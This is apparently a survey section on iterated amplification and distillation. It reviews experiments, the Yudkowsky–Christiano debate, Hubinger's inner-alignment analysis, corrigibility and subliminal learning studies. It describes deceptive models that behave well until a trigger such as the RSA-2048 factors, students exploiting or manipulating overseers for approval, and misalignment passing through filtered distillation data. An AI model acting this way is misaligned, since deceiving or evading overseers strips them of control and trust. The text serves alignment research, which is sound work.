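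The main difficulty was that errors accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, given only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. People rated each summary only against the text it was based on, so a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake could get a good rating, and training would reward it. Whole-book summaries scored lower than those at any single level. More training at the higher levels didn't fix this, and the last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

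The experiment also favours the version of IDA that trains the student with rewards. On single passages, Wu and colleagues compared a model trained to imitate 20,000 human summaries with one trained on 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons. The second model was clearly better, and people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

The project tested amplification with real people, but only part of distillation. The model learned to do each step as an assisted person would, but it still needed the whole tree of steps to summarise a book. Wu and colleagues did not train a model to go straight from book to summary, which would have required a much larger context window and saved little computation, because most of the work was in reading the passages. A program did all the splitting, so the project did not test whether people or models could do it well.

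### Language models that train on answers built from parts

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran the full loop with language models and without people. A model first learns to solve simple problems from correct answers. In each later round, it solves the parts of harder problems, a fixed rule combines its answers, and the model trains to give the combined answer directly. They compared this model with one that trains on its own direct answers to the same problems.

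Let *ρ* be the share of combined answers that are wrong, *ε* the share with at least one wrong part, and *ξ* the share that would be wrong even if every part were right. Then

$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi$$

and combining parts gives better training answers whenever *ε* + *ξ* is less than the model's error when it answers directly. The new model's own error can reach 2*ρ*, even with unlimited data and perfect training. It may disagree with its training answers on a share *ρ* of the questions, and those answers may be wrong on a different share *ρ*. If each harder question has two parts, this worst case grows fourfold every round.

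Three sets of small models showed how the loop can fail in practice:

- **Wrong parts.** One set found routes through a growing chain of rooms. Models that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while those that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%.
- **A wrong rule.** Another set learned to add long numbers by adding blocks of digits and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. Training broke down until the researchers removed sums in which a digit carried from one block to the next. The models could then solve such sums anyway, perhaps because they had learned to carry within blocks.
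- **Missing cases.** The third set looked for the longest run of a repeated symbol by taking the longer of the runs found in two halves. This misses runs that cross the middle. Removing those examples made the training answers correct, but accuracy still fell to nearly zero on runs at least three symbols longer than any in either half.

The method also worked on more realistic tasks. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters learned 119 text-processing commands, then trained for three rounds on programs that chained two, three and four of them. It solved 88% of test programs with two to six commands, so it could handle longer chains than it had trained on. When the test programs used only commands that had never appeared in a training chain, it solved 46%, although it had learned each one individually. The model that trained on its own direct answers made little progress.

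In another test, models answered questions such as "When did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" They first found the person, King George III, and then the year he died, 1820. After training on these answers, they did better at answering such questions in one step. The smallest model improved least, and 45% of its first-round training answers were correct, compared with 65% for the largest.

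This is the clearest recent test of both amplification and distillation, and its results on ability are encouraging. But as in 2018, the researchers supplied the method for splitting each problem. All the problems also had definite answers.

Other groups have copies of a model discuss a problem instead of splitting it up. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), the copies answer a question, read summaries of one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. One model then trains on the answers that agree with the vote. That model's progress often levelled off after several rounds because the winning answers were too similar in style and method. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) combines such debates with reinforcement learning. Both methods work without known correct answers.

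Improvement can also stall over repeated rounds when a model learns from its own successes. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained models on their own solutions to string puzzles, keeping only those that an exact checker confirmed. Accuracy rose each round, but the gains did not accelerate, and in every run the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts. *ReSAIL* (2026) found that repeated self-distillation did not reliably keep improving an agent on simulated household tasks.

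Splitting a problem into parts may get past this limit, because it can produce answers the model would hardly ever find by trying the whole problem at once. Shin and colleagues gave a small model chains of five string operations. With reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. After brief training on answers combined from the parts, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with the same reinforcement learning.

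A model can also learn to do the splitting. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model divides a long document and calls copies of itself on the pieces. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 examples of this process improved its results by a median of 28.3% over four tasks. The trained model still calls copies of itself, so this training corresponds to training H′ in the 2018 experiments, without the step in which A learns to answer alone.

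### Models said to embody IDA

The American company Deep Cogito says it trains its language models by IDA. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes an amplification step that uses extra computation to get better answers, and a distillation step that trains the model to produce them with less. The extra computation comes from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses, according to a footnote. The company started from existing Llama and Qwen models and released versions with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

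Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to models of up to 671 billion parameters. The largest model matched the performance of a recent version of DeepSeek's R1 while using 60% shorter reasoning. Training all eight of the company's models cost less than $3.5 million. The announcement compares the method to AlphaGo.

That comparison describes the method more accurately than the name does. It is expert iteration with reasoning in place of tree search, and neither announcement mentions a person who splits questions and combines the replies. The first calls IDA an "alignment strategy", but both report only tests of ability. They also compare the finished models with other companies' models and give no results for individual rounds, so it is hard to tell how much the loop contributed. In the second, the company acknowledges that it still needs ways to supervise systems much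 smarter than people.

In a survey of alignment research, Ji and colleagues make the narrower claim that DeepMind's Gato proves the distillation step can work. But Gato's teachers were separately trained agents, not teams of copies of Gato, and DeepMind's researchers measured only how well it performed its tasks, not whether it was aligned.

Large developers have adopted amplification more as a plan than as a training method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train an aligned model, starting with amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. Developers would then use the improved judgements to guide the model's behaviour, and work out which situations need oversight for that behaviour to carry over to other situations. The second line, which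 includes monitoring and restricted access, is meant to limit the harm if the first fails.

This plan shares IDA's premise that unaided people can't supervise systems far more capable than themselves, but it doesn't depend on repeated distillation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight methods in production.

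### Comparison with the proposal, part by part

The table includes repeated MOPD, in which developers train new specialists from the merged student and merge them again.

| System | Who directs amplification | What defines a better answer | Check on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA as proposed | A person working with copies of the model | The person's judgement | Oversight of each new model by the person and the previous one |
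| 2018 experiments | A hand-written program, then a model imitating it | The program's rules and the facts it looks up | None |
| Book summarisation | A program splits the book, and people write or judge summaries | People's preferences | None beyond the ratings of summaries |
| Shin and colleagues | Ready-made splits and fixed rules for combining | Correct answers to the simple parts | None |
| Deep Cogito | An automated procedure | Longer reasoning, answer checks and multiple samples | None reported |
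| Repeated MOPD | Developers, who choose the domains and rewards | The reward in each domain | None in the two-round experiment |

Book summarisation comes closest to IDA, because people judged how good the summaries were and the model helped them do so. It is also the only one of these systems in which people worked with the model's help throughout training.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says IDA is supposed to produce aligned models because every ability and behaviour in the stronger model originates in human supervision. This isn't true of models like Deep Cogito's, which start with abilities and habits from earlier developers' training. Even if a person directed every later round, the first model might already have traits that the person would not approve of.

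Repeated MOPD also differs from IDA in that its specialists improve through reinforcement learning rather than by consulting copies of the current model. It therefore depends less on whether people can split up hard problems, but it relies on the kind of rewards that IDA tries to avoid. Each round trains the specialists harder on those rewards, and any flaw in the rewards can pass into the merged model.

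## Whether alignment would survive repeated distillation

None of the experiments in the last section measured whether a model's values survived repeated amplification and distillation, so the case for IDA's safety still rests on Cotra's argument by induction. That argument requires every distillation and every amplification to preserve alignment. Critics have challenged both requirements, and Christiano has accepted several of their points but disagrees about what they imply.

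### Small losses over many rounds

If each distillation loses 1% of what matters to H, the person in the loop, about 82% (0.99<sup>20</sup>) remains after twenty rounds. This differs from errors compounding within one task because each new student learns from a slightly worse teacher.

Voting is an obvious remedy. If three copies of a model each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two err together is

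$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. But copies of one model share some of their errors, and the table shows what happens if half of each copy's errors are common to all three.

| Method | Loss per round | Left after 20 rounds | Left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| Vote of three, half of errors shared | 0.51% | 90% | 60% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 99.4% | 97% |

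*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the outputs of AI systems may be more correlated than those of people doing the same work, because the systems share weights, data and training. On questions that most copies get wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single copy.

Christiano's 2016 proposal for reliability amplification goes beyond a simple vote, because open-ended questions have many acceptable answers and good agents may choose different ones. Three agents discuss the problem and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes.

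If one agent in a hundred is malicious, a group of three will almost never contain two malicious agents, but about 3% of groups will contain exactly one. If such a group chose a proposal at random, it would pick the malicious one a third of the time, for an overall failure rate of 1%, the same as for a single agent. The method therefore helps only if the two good agents can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance. If they cut the malicious proposal's chance of being chosen from a third to a tenth, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

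Christiano adds that the good agents must be able to agree on one of the acceptable answers. In a task with many steps, he says they also need a shared plan that any of them could continue, because a group that adopts one agent's private plan then depends on that agent. He also requires the agents to have similar abilities, because a malicious superintelligence could probably talk two people into almost anything.

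Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem. Let one round of amplification add *G* units of ability and multiply the failure rate by *A*, and let one round of voting cost *C* units and divide the failure rate by *B*. The combination makes progress on both if

$$\frac{G}{\ln A} > \frac{C}{\ln B}$$

If amplification makes failures ten times as common and a vote makes them a third as common, it takes about 2.1 votes to reverse the increase. Each vote must then reduce ability by less than 48% of what amplification added. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some method meets this condition.

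### Imperfect copies of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known critique of IDA in 2018. He agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and considered this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he objected that nobody could get an exact imitation safely.

Imitating someone exactly is often harder than outperforming them. A Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose play no scholar could distinguish from his. In Yudkowsky's view, a model that could imitate people closely enough for IDA would already be a very powerful AI. Developers would need some other way to make that AI safe before using it to start the process.

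If the imitation is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that differs from him only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. A copy that merely fools human judges could have any harmful property that the judges can't detect. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

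Christiano replied that he didn't expect perfect imitation either. A student model could make many mistakes, as long as it never worked towards a harmful goal. He relied on two other safeguards to ensure this. The first is an overseer that is smarter than the student and can see enough of its reasoning to notice harmful side effects, perhaps because the two share weights. The second is a set of methods for preventing rare but catastrophic failures. He said if either safeguard proved impossible, he would largely agree that his approach was doomed.

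Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much human input one early idea would need. The idea was to train a million different predictors of human behaviour, consult real people whenever the predictors disagreed, and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano thought a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor might be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He also thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a system uncompetitive.

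Another difficulty arises once the team of H and its assistants can do things that the student can't learn. The student then has to fall short somehow, and the measure of closeness used in training affects how. The closest copy by an ordinary measure might not be a good one. According to a participant in an email discussion among IDA researchers, Christiano saw this as a big problem for pure imitation.

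### Students that behave differently outside training

A student model can reproduce every training answer and still pursue a different goal in new situations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates this problem from the choice of what to imitate. A proposal has outer alignment if people would be happy with a model that pursued the training objective. It has inner alignment if training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one with a different aim that happens to do well in training.

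Hubinger calls IDA "imitative amplification" when the student copies the team's answers. With unlimited data, computing power and model size, it would approach HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another. Its outer alignment then depends on what those people do. Developers could choose and instruct them, which gives some hope of making the tree safe, but its members might still carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. Real training never reaches this limit, so inner alignment remains in question.

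The hardest case is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training to avoid being changed but plans to act differently later. Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. Nobody could construct that input during training, but someone might publish the factors years later. A model could also look for a recent date.

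Even without deception, good behaviour in training gives limited assurance. Suppose that a model behaves acceptably in *m* training calls, that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, and that later calls come from the same distribution as the training calls. The chance of at least one failure in the next *n* calls is then

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million acceptable calls, the chance of at least one unacceptable call is about 1% in the next 10,000 calls and 50% in the next million. The formula assumes that later calls come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a deceptive model, whose behavior depends on differences between training and use.

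### Teachers that inspect their students

Hubinger's remedy is intermittent oversight, in which H and the copies inspect the student as well as teach it. Every time the target of imitation changes, they look at the student's internal computations and try to provoke it into behaving badly. The inspections have to be frequent, because a student that has already become deceptive may start hiding the evidence.

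Relaxed adversarial training includes the team's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the student's training loss, which could steer the student away from deception before it develops. The team can describe a kind of input, such as any text containing the factors of RSA-2048, without producing one. It then estimates how likely such an input is and how likely the student is to misbehave if it appears. Estimating the chance of misbehavior without an actual example would require very good tools for understanding the student's reasoning.

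It may be easier to test for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia. A myopic student chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and ignores the answer's later consequences, so it would have no reason to behave well now to gain something later.

The team is always at least as strong as the teams that the student has imitated. But the student can become stronger than those teams if it finds more efficient ways to produce their answers, and IDA needs this kind of compression to keep its computation manageable. Even a student weaker than its inspector might be able to hide its aims. Training against the inspector's judgement adds the risk that the student learns to look safe without being safe.

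The inspecting team relies on copies of a model much like the student, so a flaw in that model could also compromise the inspection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using an older version that developers still trust. If the older version found a problem, it could search the saved checkpoints to find where the problem began, and developers would retrain from just before that point. A binary search of a thousand checkpoints would take about ten inspections. This works only if a student can't learn to fool the older version between inspections.

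In early 2018 Christiano discussed three methods for preventing catastrophic failures:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | An adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and the model trains on them | Some failures may be too hard to find |
| Verification | A program proves that no input causes such behaviour | Someone must define the behaviour precisely |
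| Transparency | The overseer examines the model's internal reasoning | The model may be too complex to understand |

He illustrated the difficulty of adversarial training by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds to find. The 20th would take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, but outside training the model might run into the 40th by chance. He was more hopeful about transparency, because training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that it exercises. Any part intelligent enough to plan harm must therefore already be active on training examples, where an overseer could look for it.

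Amplification could help with all three methods by providing an overseer smarter than the student. It could also help define bad behaviour, since developers with a trusted model of H could use it to build a trusted model of the whole team. A commenter doubted that this would be practical, because verification normally involves applying the definition very many times, and here each application would require the team. Christiano thought all three methods looked very difficult but had found no decisive obstacle.

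*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the first method on a small scale. The researchers trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets injured, and people used a tool to look for injuries the filter missed. Training the filter on these misses roughly doubled the time people needed to find new ones, but a guarantee against rare catastrophes would need a far larger improvement.

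### What a safe student would cost

Safety measures that limit what the student can learn may also make it less capable. In a 2019 forum discussion, one commenter gave OpenAI a 5% chance of building an aligned agent by IDA in at most twice the usual time. The commenter argued that a developer could replace the safe distillation step in any IDA system with the strongest unrestricted learning method of the day. They expected the resulting agent to be much more capable, and concluded that a safe distillation step would make IDA uncompetitive.

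Another participant broadly agreed, since developers who optimise only for efficiency will probably get more of it than those who also optimise for safety. But they wondered whether to defer to Christiano, whose greater optimism came from thinking about the details.

The commenter still thought amplification was perhaps the most promising way to build aligned and powerful systems, but suggested that governments might have to limit who can buy large amounts of computing power. Christiano had argued in an interview that early technical work would show whether such drastic policies were necessary. The other participant replied that failure would be hard to interpret. Little progress on a project might mean that competitive safe AI is impossible, or that the researchers chose the wrong method or started too early.

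### Copying answers or seeking approval

In IDA, the student can either copy the team's answers or try to earn its approval. These two versions differ in safety because the team's judgement will have flaws. Suppose one possible answer in a thousand is harmful but so persuasive that the team would give it the top rating. A student that copies the team gives such an answer only if the team would have written it, but a student that considers 5,000 possible answers and picks the one with the highest rating has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of them.

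Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without an explicit search, because whenever the student happens to give such an answer, the high reward makes similar answers more likely. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes exploiting the overseer as part of the training objective in such methods. This doesn't require a clever student. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo was a weak Go player, but training had rewarded it for finding KataGo's particular mistakes.

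Hubinger calls this version approval-based amplification. In the limit, it produces a tree in which people alternate with models that optimize for their approval, so we can no longer claim that all the planning comes from people. A student trained this way may also be more likely to hide facts from H during inspections.

Training on approval also has advantages over copying. People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had, so a student trained on approval might become more capable than one that copies. Random mistakes also do less damage. Christiano pointed out in his 2016 proposal that if the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The student should still learn to avoid seriously harmful actions, whereas one that copied the overseer would learn to reproduce the 1% of failures. Approval is dangerous mainly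 when the overseer makes the same mistake consistently, since the student can then learn to trigger it.

Even a student that only copies the team can end up imitating the results of a search for approval. If H can't solve a problem by splitting it up, H might ask the copies for thousands of proposals and choose the most convincing one, which the student would then learn to imitate. In a discussion of Hubinger's analysis, one researcher worried that many problems would require this kind of search. Hubinger was less concerned, since people in the tree could follow an instruction not to search this way.

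Other methods limit the incentive to fool the overseer while keeping some kind of approval. Hubinger notes that H could decide on an answer before seeing the student's, then score the student by how close it came. In the limit, this is the same as imitation. In a 2025 AXRP interview, David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed MONA, a method in which the overseer considers an action's long-term value but the agent learns to maximise only the approval for its current step. This reduces the incentive to trick the overseer over several steps, but a single action that fools the overseer can still earn a high reward.

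Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, also distinguishes two kinds of agent, drawing on work by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise a person's future approval may plan to brainwash that person. An agent that judges its plans by what the person would think of them now would reject the same plan, because the person, not yet brainwashed, would object. Byrnes compares the second agent to people who take pride in their honesty because someone they admire values it. They usually won't want to trick that person into thinking them honest.

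In practice, the agent would need to judge billions of plans, too many for a person to review, so it would have to use a learned model of the person. That model could be wrong, and it couldn't judge plans that depend on ideas the person has never encountered. Byrnes doesn't think IDA solves either problem, and he doubts that agents built by imitation would be powerful enough to matter much. He also says he has no complete plan of his own.

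### Aligned parts in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky raised a separate difficulty with amplification. He imagined an organisation, much like Christiano's textbook team, whose members each work for a single day and never get as far as learning calculus, yet must together invent an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on it. If nobody in the organisation understands the method, the members may be following rules that add up to an intelligence none of them understands. They could all be good people without knowing whether their work was being used for good or evil.

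Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever earns the highest rating. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them so that they become more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He accepted that the combined system could become misaligned if its agents set up such a search themselves. For example, they might run a program that generates plans and keeps those they like best, which could produce plans that manipulate them.

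The disagreement was therefore about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small parts without relying on a powerful process that they don't understand. Christiano hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks, but Ought's trials with people were too small to do so.

### Corrigibility and self-correction

Christiano expects alignment to last mainly because a system may help to repair its own faults. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. A corrigible agent turns off when its overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to.

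Suppose such an agent is slightly mistaken about what its overseer wants. It still knows that the overseer would want the mistake fixed, so when it helps design a successor, it will try to give the successor the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. In the same way, a team of corrigible agents would try to notice and correct any drift in its values.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *d<sub>n</sub>* be the system's departure from what the overseer wants after *n* rounds. Each round adds a new error *e* and multiplies the existing departure by *r*:

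$$d_{n+1} = r\,d_n + e$$

Suppose each round adds a departure *e* of 1%. With no correction, *r* is 1 and the total departure reaches 20% after twenty rounds. If the system repairs half of the existing departure each round, *r* is 0.5 and the total never exceeds 2%. But if each fault makes the system slightly worse at finding faults, so that *r* is 1.1, the total reaches 57% after twenty rounds.

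Christiano in effect claims that *r* is below 1 for a wide range of starting points. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. The balance beam describes an agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, since a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries.

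Christiano thinks corrigibility is easy to teach because an agent doesn't need to understand human values in detail to predict that people dislike being lied to, and more capable agents should predict this better. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then interpret the same principle in an extreme way once it becomes more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, so the agent wouldn't treat it as an explicit rule to reconsider. He conceded that his argument was informal, and that learned corrigibility alone can't protect against an agent that behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

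Later critics questioned whether corrigibility is stable. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that an agent's goals may change as it learns and reflects, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Another objection was that a system can drift in many ways, and corrigibility would have to be stable against all of them. A defender answered that one argument could cover every case, because a corrigible agent would have the same reason to correct each kind of drift.

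In 2024 the researcher Max Harms accepted that there may be a range of nearly corrigible agents that become more corrigible, but rejected Christiano's view of how to get one. Harms argued that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't automatically make it corrigible, and that developers should make corrigibility its only goal. Satisfying preferences can also conflict with corrigibility. If someone wants an AI to act on its own judgement and resist later changes so that others can rely on it, an AI aligned with that wish wouldn't be corrigible. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) discusses whether human values could have the same self-correcting property, which would weaken the case for aiming at corrigibility instead.

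### How the argument has changed

Christiano remained relatively optimistic about IDA for several years. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* contrasts his hopes for verification, transparency and adversarial training with the pessimism of MIRI researchers, who thought his proposals hid the main difficulties without solving them. He later recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought something like IDA might work without too many big changes. He also said there had always been a story about how it might fail, and he eventually moved on to other algorithms.

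Developers now apply a version of the inductive argument to AI systems that help align their successors. In a public exchange in November 2025, one participant argued that an aligned model can supervise the next, slightly more capable one, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was a good enough starting point. The participant cited as evidence that IDA works an experiment in which non-experts, helped by a model, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model.

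Another participant replied that combining people and models helps because they currently have different strengths. This advantage would disappear if models became better than people at everything. Models have also learned from human experts' writing, and training can bring out that expertise, but they have no superhuman writing to learn from. To test IDA's central idea, researchers would need to give the overseer more computing power than the student and see whether that is enough.

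Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, agreed that using each model to align the next was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of success. He thought current models were quite well aligned but expected the gap between each new model and its overseer to grow. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could also align the successor with itself. Others disputed that the gap is growing, since progress looks steady on some scales and exponential on others. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to find alignment problems.

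That review depends on people being able to understand what the models do. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes supervising work that people can't follow as an unsolved problem. Its author's team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise difficult tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. Their best guess about why was that the tasks they had reliable labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which made those tasks poor tests of methods that use reasoning to improve oversight.

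## Traits a student picks up without being taught them

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that does not mention or show it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists then named the owl as their favourite animal far more often. If harmful traits spread this way, an overseer in IDA could check every training answer, find nothing harmful, and still pass a flaw on to the next model.

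### Owls and misalignment in lists of numbers

The owl experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and had four steps:

1. The researchers made the teacher by giving the model a standing instruction, called a system prompt, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
2. The teacher continued short lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter removed every answer that was not a plain list of numbers. This discarded 23% to 38% of the answers, depending on the teacher, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
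4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, went through these lists ten times in training.

The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students also shifted towards their teachers' choices for the other four animals and all five trees in the experiment. Numbers from a teacher with no special instruction, or from teachers instructed to love something else, caused no comparable shift.

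Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had found makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They also trained two control teachers, one on secure code and one on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. All three teachers wrote number lists, and the filter now also rejected any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a second version, the teachers wrote out solutions to grade-school math problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of misalignment, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's work.

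| Training data | Misaligned answers, student of the misaligned teacher | Misaligned answers, students of the control teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | About 10% | Under 1% |
| Mathematics solutions | About 8% | Under 1% |

The test questions were neutral, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. The original GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to them. Some of the students' answers recommended murder or the elimination of humanity, which went far beyond anything in the training data.

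Clues that the filters missed are unlikely to explain the transfer. The number lists used only 16 different characters, and a model asked to identify the teacher's trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the same lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, instead of training on them, did not change its preferences. Students also did not reliably pick up traits from a different kind of model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other and reportedly share a starting model.

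### Why imitation on one subject affects others

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters, *θ*<sub>0</sub>. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's outputs for an input *x*, and let *J*(*x*) record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher takes a small step of size *ε* in some direction *d*. To a first approximation, its outputs change by

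$$f_{\text{teacher}}(x)-f_0(x)\approx \varepsilon J(x)\,d$$

The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, on any collection of inputs. With a learning rate of *η*, its parameters change by

$$s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(x)-f_0(x)\big)\right]\approx \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d\right]$$

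To see whether the two steps point the same way, take their inner product:

$$d\cdot s\approx \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,d\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs were. Suppose the teacher's own step reduced some loss *L*, such as one that favours answers about owls. Then *d* = −∇*L*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>), and the student's step changes that loss by about

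$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot s=-\,d\cdot s\le 0$$

Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make the student better at the other task the teacher learned. The full proof also covers the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this works. Its score for a certain number is *u* + *v*, and its score for "owl" is *u*. The teacher's training raises *u* by 0.1, so both scores rise by 0.1. The student is trained to match only the number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so a gradient step of the right size raises each by 0.05. The number scores now match, and the student's owl score has risen half as much as the teacher's. In a model with a different starting point, the owl score might be −*v* instead, and the same step would lower it.

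The theorem covers one small step and the teacher's complete outputs, whereas real students take many steps and usually train on filtered samples. It also shows only that the overall loss improves, so some individual answers could still move away from the teacher's. Finally, it shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer, but not that it is necessary.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it extra outputs unrelated to digits, and trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy, although it had seen no digits or labels. Hinton's group, by comparison, had removed only the 3s from a student's training images. The method failed when the student and teacher had different starting points, but some of the effect returned if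 the student had first learned to imitate the teacher's initial state. Distilling one model into another might therefore make later hidden transfer more likely.

### When the student writes its own training text

The students in those language-model experiments learned from text their teachers had written. In the on-policy method that developers now use to merge specialists, the teacher only scores the student's text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment can still pass from teacher to student this way.

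The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice or critiques in sport. The student started from the same aligned model and trained on harmless prompts covering 29 topics. They compared three methods: fine-tuning on the teacher's text, off-policy distillation with the teacher's full distribution over tokens, and on-policy distillation with the sampled-token loss. In the first two, they filtered out the teacher's misaligned answers. They then repeated the experiment with competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

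The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation, full distribution | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation, sampled token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

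On the general prompts, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning did, even though the student trained only on text it had generated. On mathematics, the two methods were about equal. Askin and colleagues suggest that on-policy training is effective because the teacher's guidance applies to the kind of text the student is already likely to write.

The teacher must have changed the student through its scores for harmless text, rather than by reinforcing occasional harmful answers. The researchers screened a Qwen3-14B student's answers during training and removed the misaligned ones before each update. They kept 80% to 85% of the answers, and the student still became as misaligned as it did without screening.

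In distillation, the text and the teacher's feedback on it are separate, so the researchers could also vary them independently. In the next experiment, one misaligned model wrote the answers and another supplied the probabilities for off-policy distillation. One of these models had learned to give bad tutoring in medicine and the other to write bad summaries about sport.

| Teacher supplying the probabilities | Model writing the answers | Misaligned, medical tutoring | Misaligned, sports summaries | Average over four kinds of request |
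|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 25.8% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5% | 26.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5% | 24.5% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher moved the average by at least 35 points, compared with less than four for changing the writer. The teacher also determined which requests produced misaligned answers. The choice of data mainly affected how much misalignment the student picked up, as the lower rates on mathematics show. Even when the student trained on the correct solutions supplied with the problems, a misaligned teacher's probabilities raised the student's rate of misaligned answers to 21.8%.

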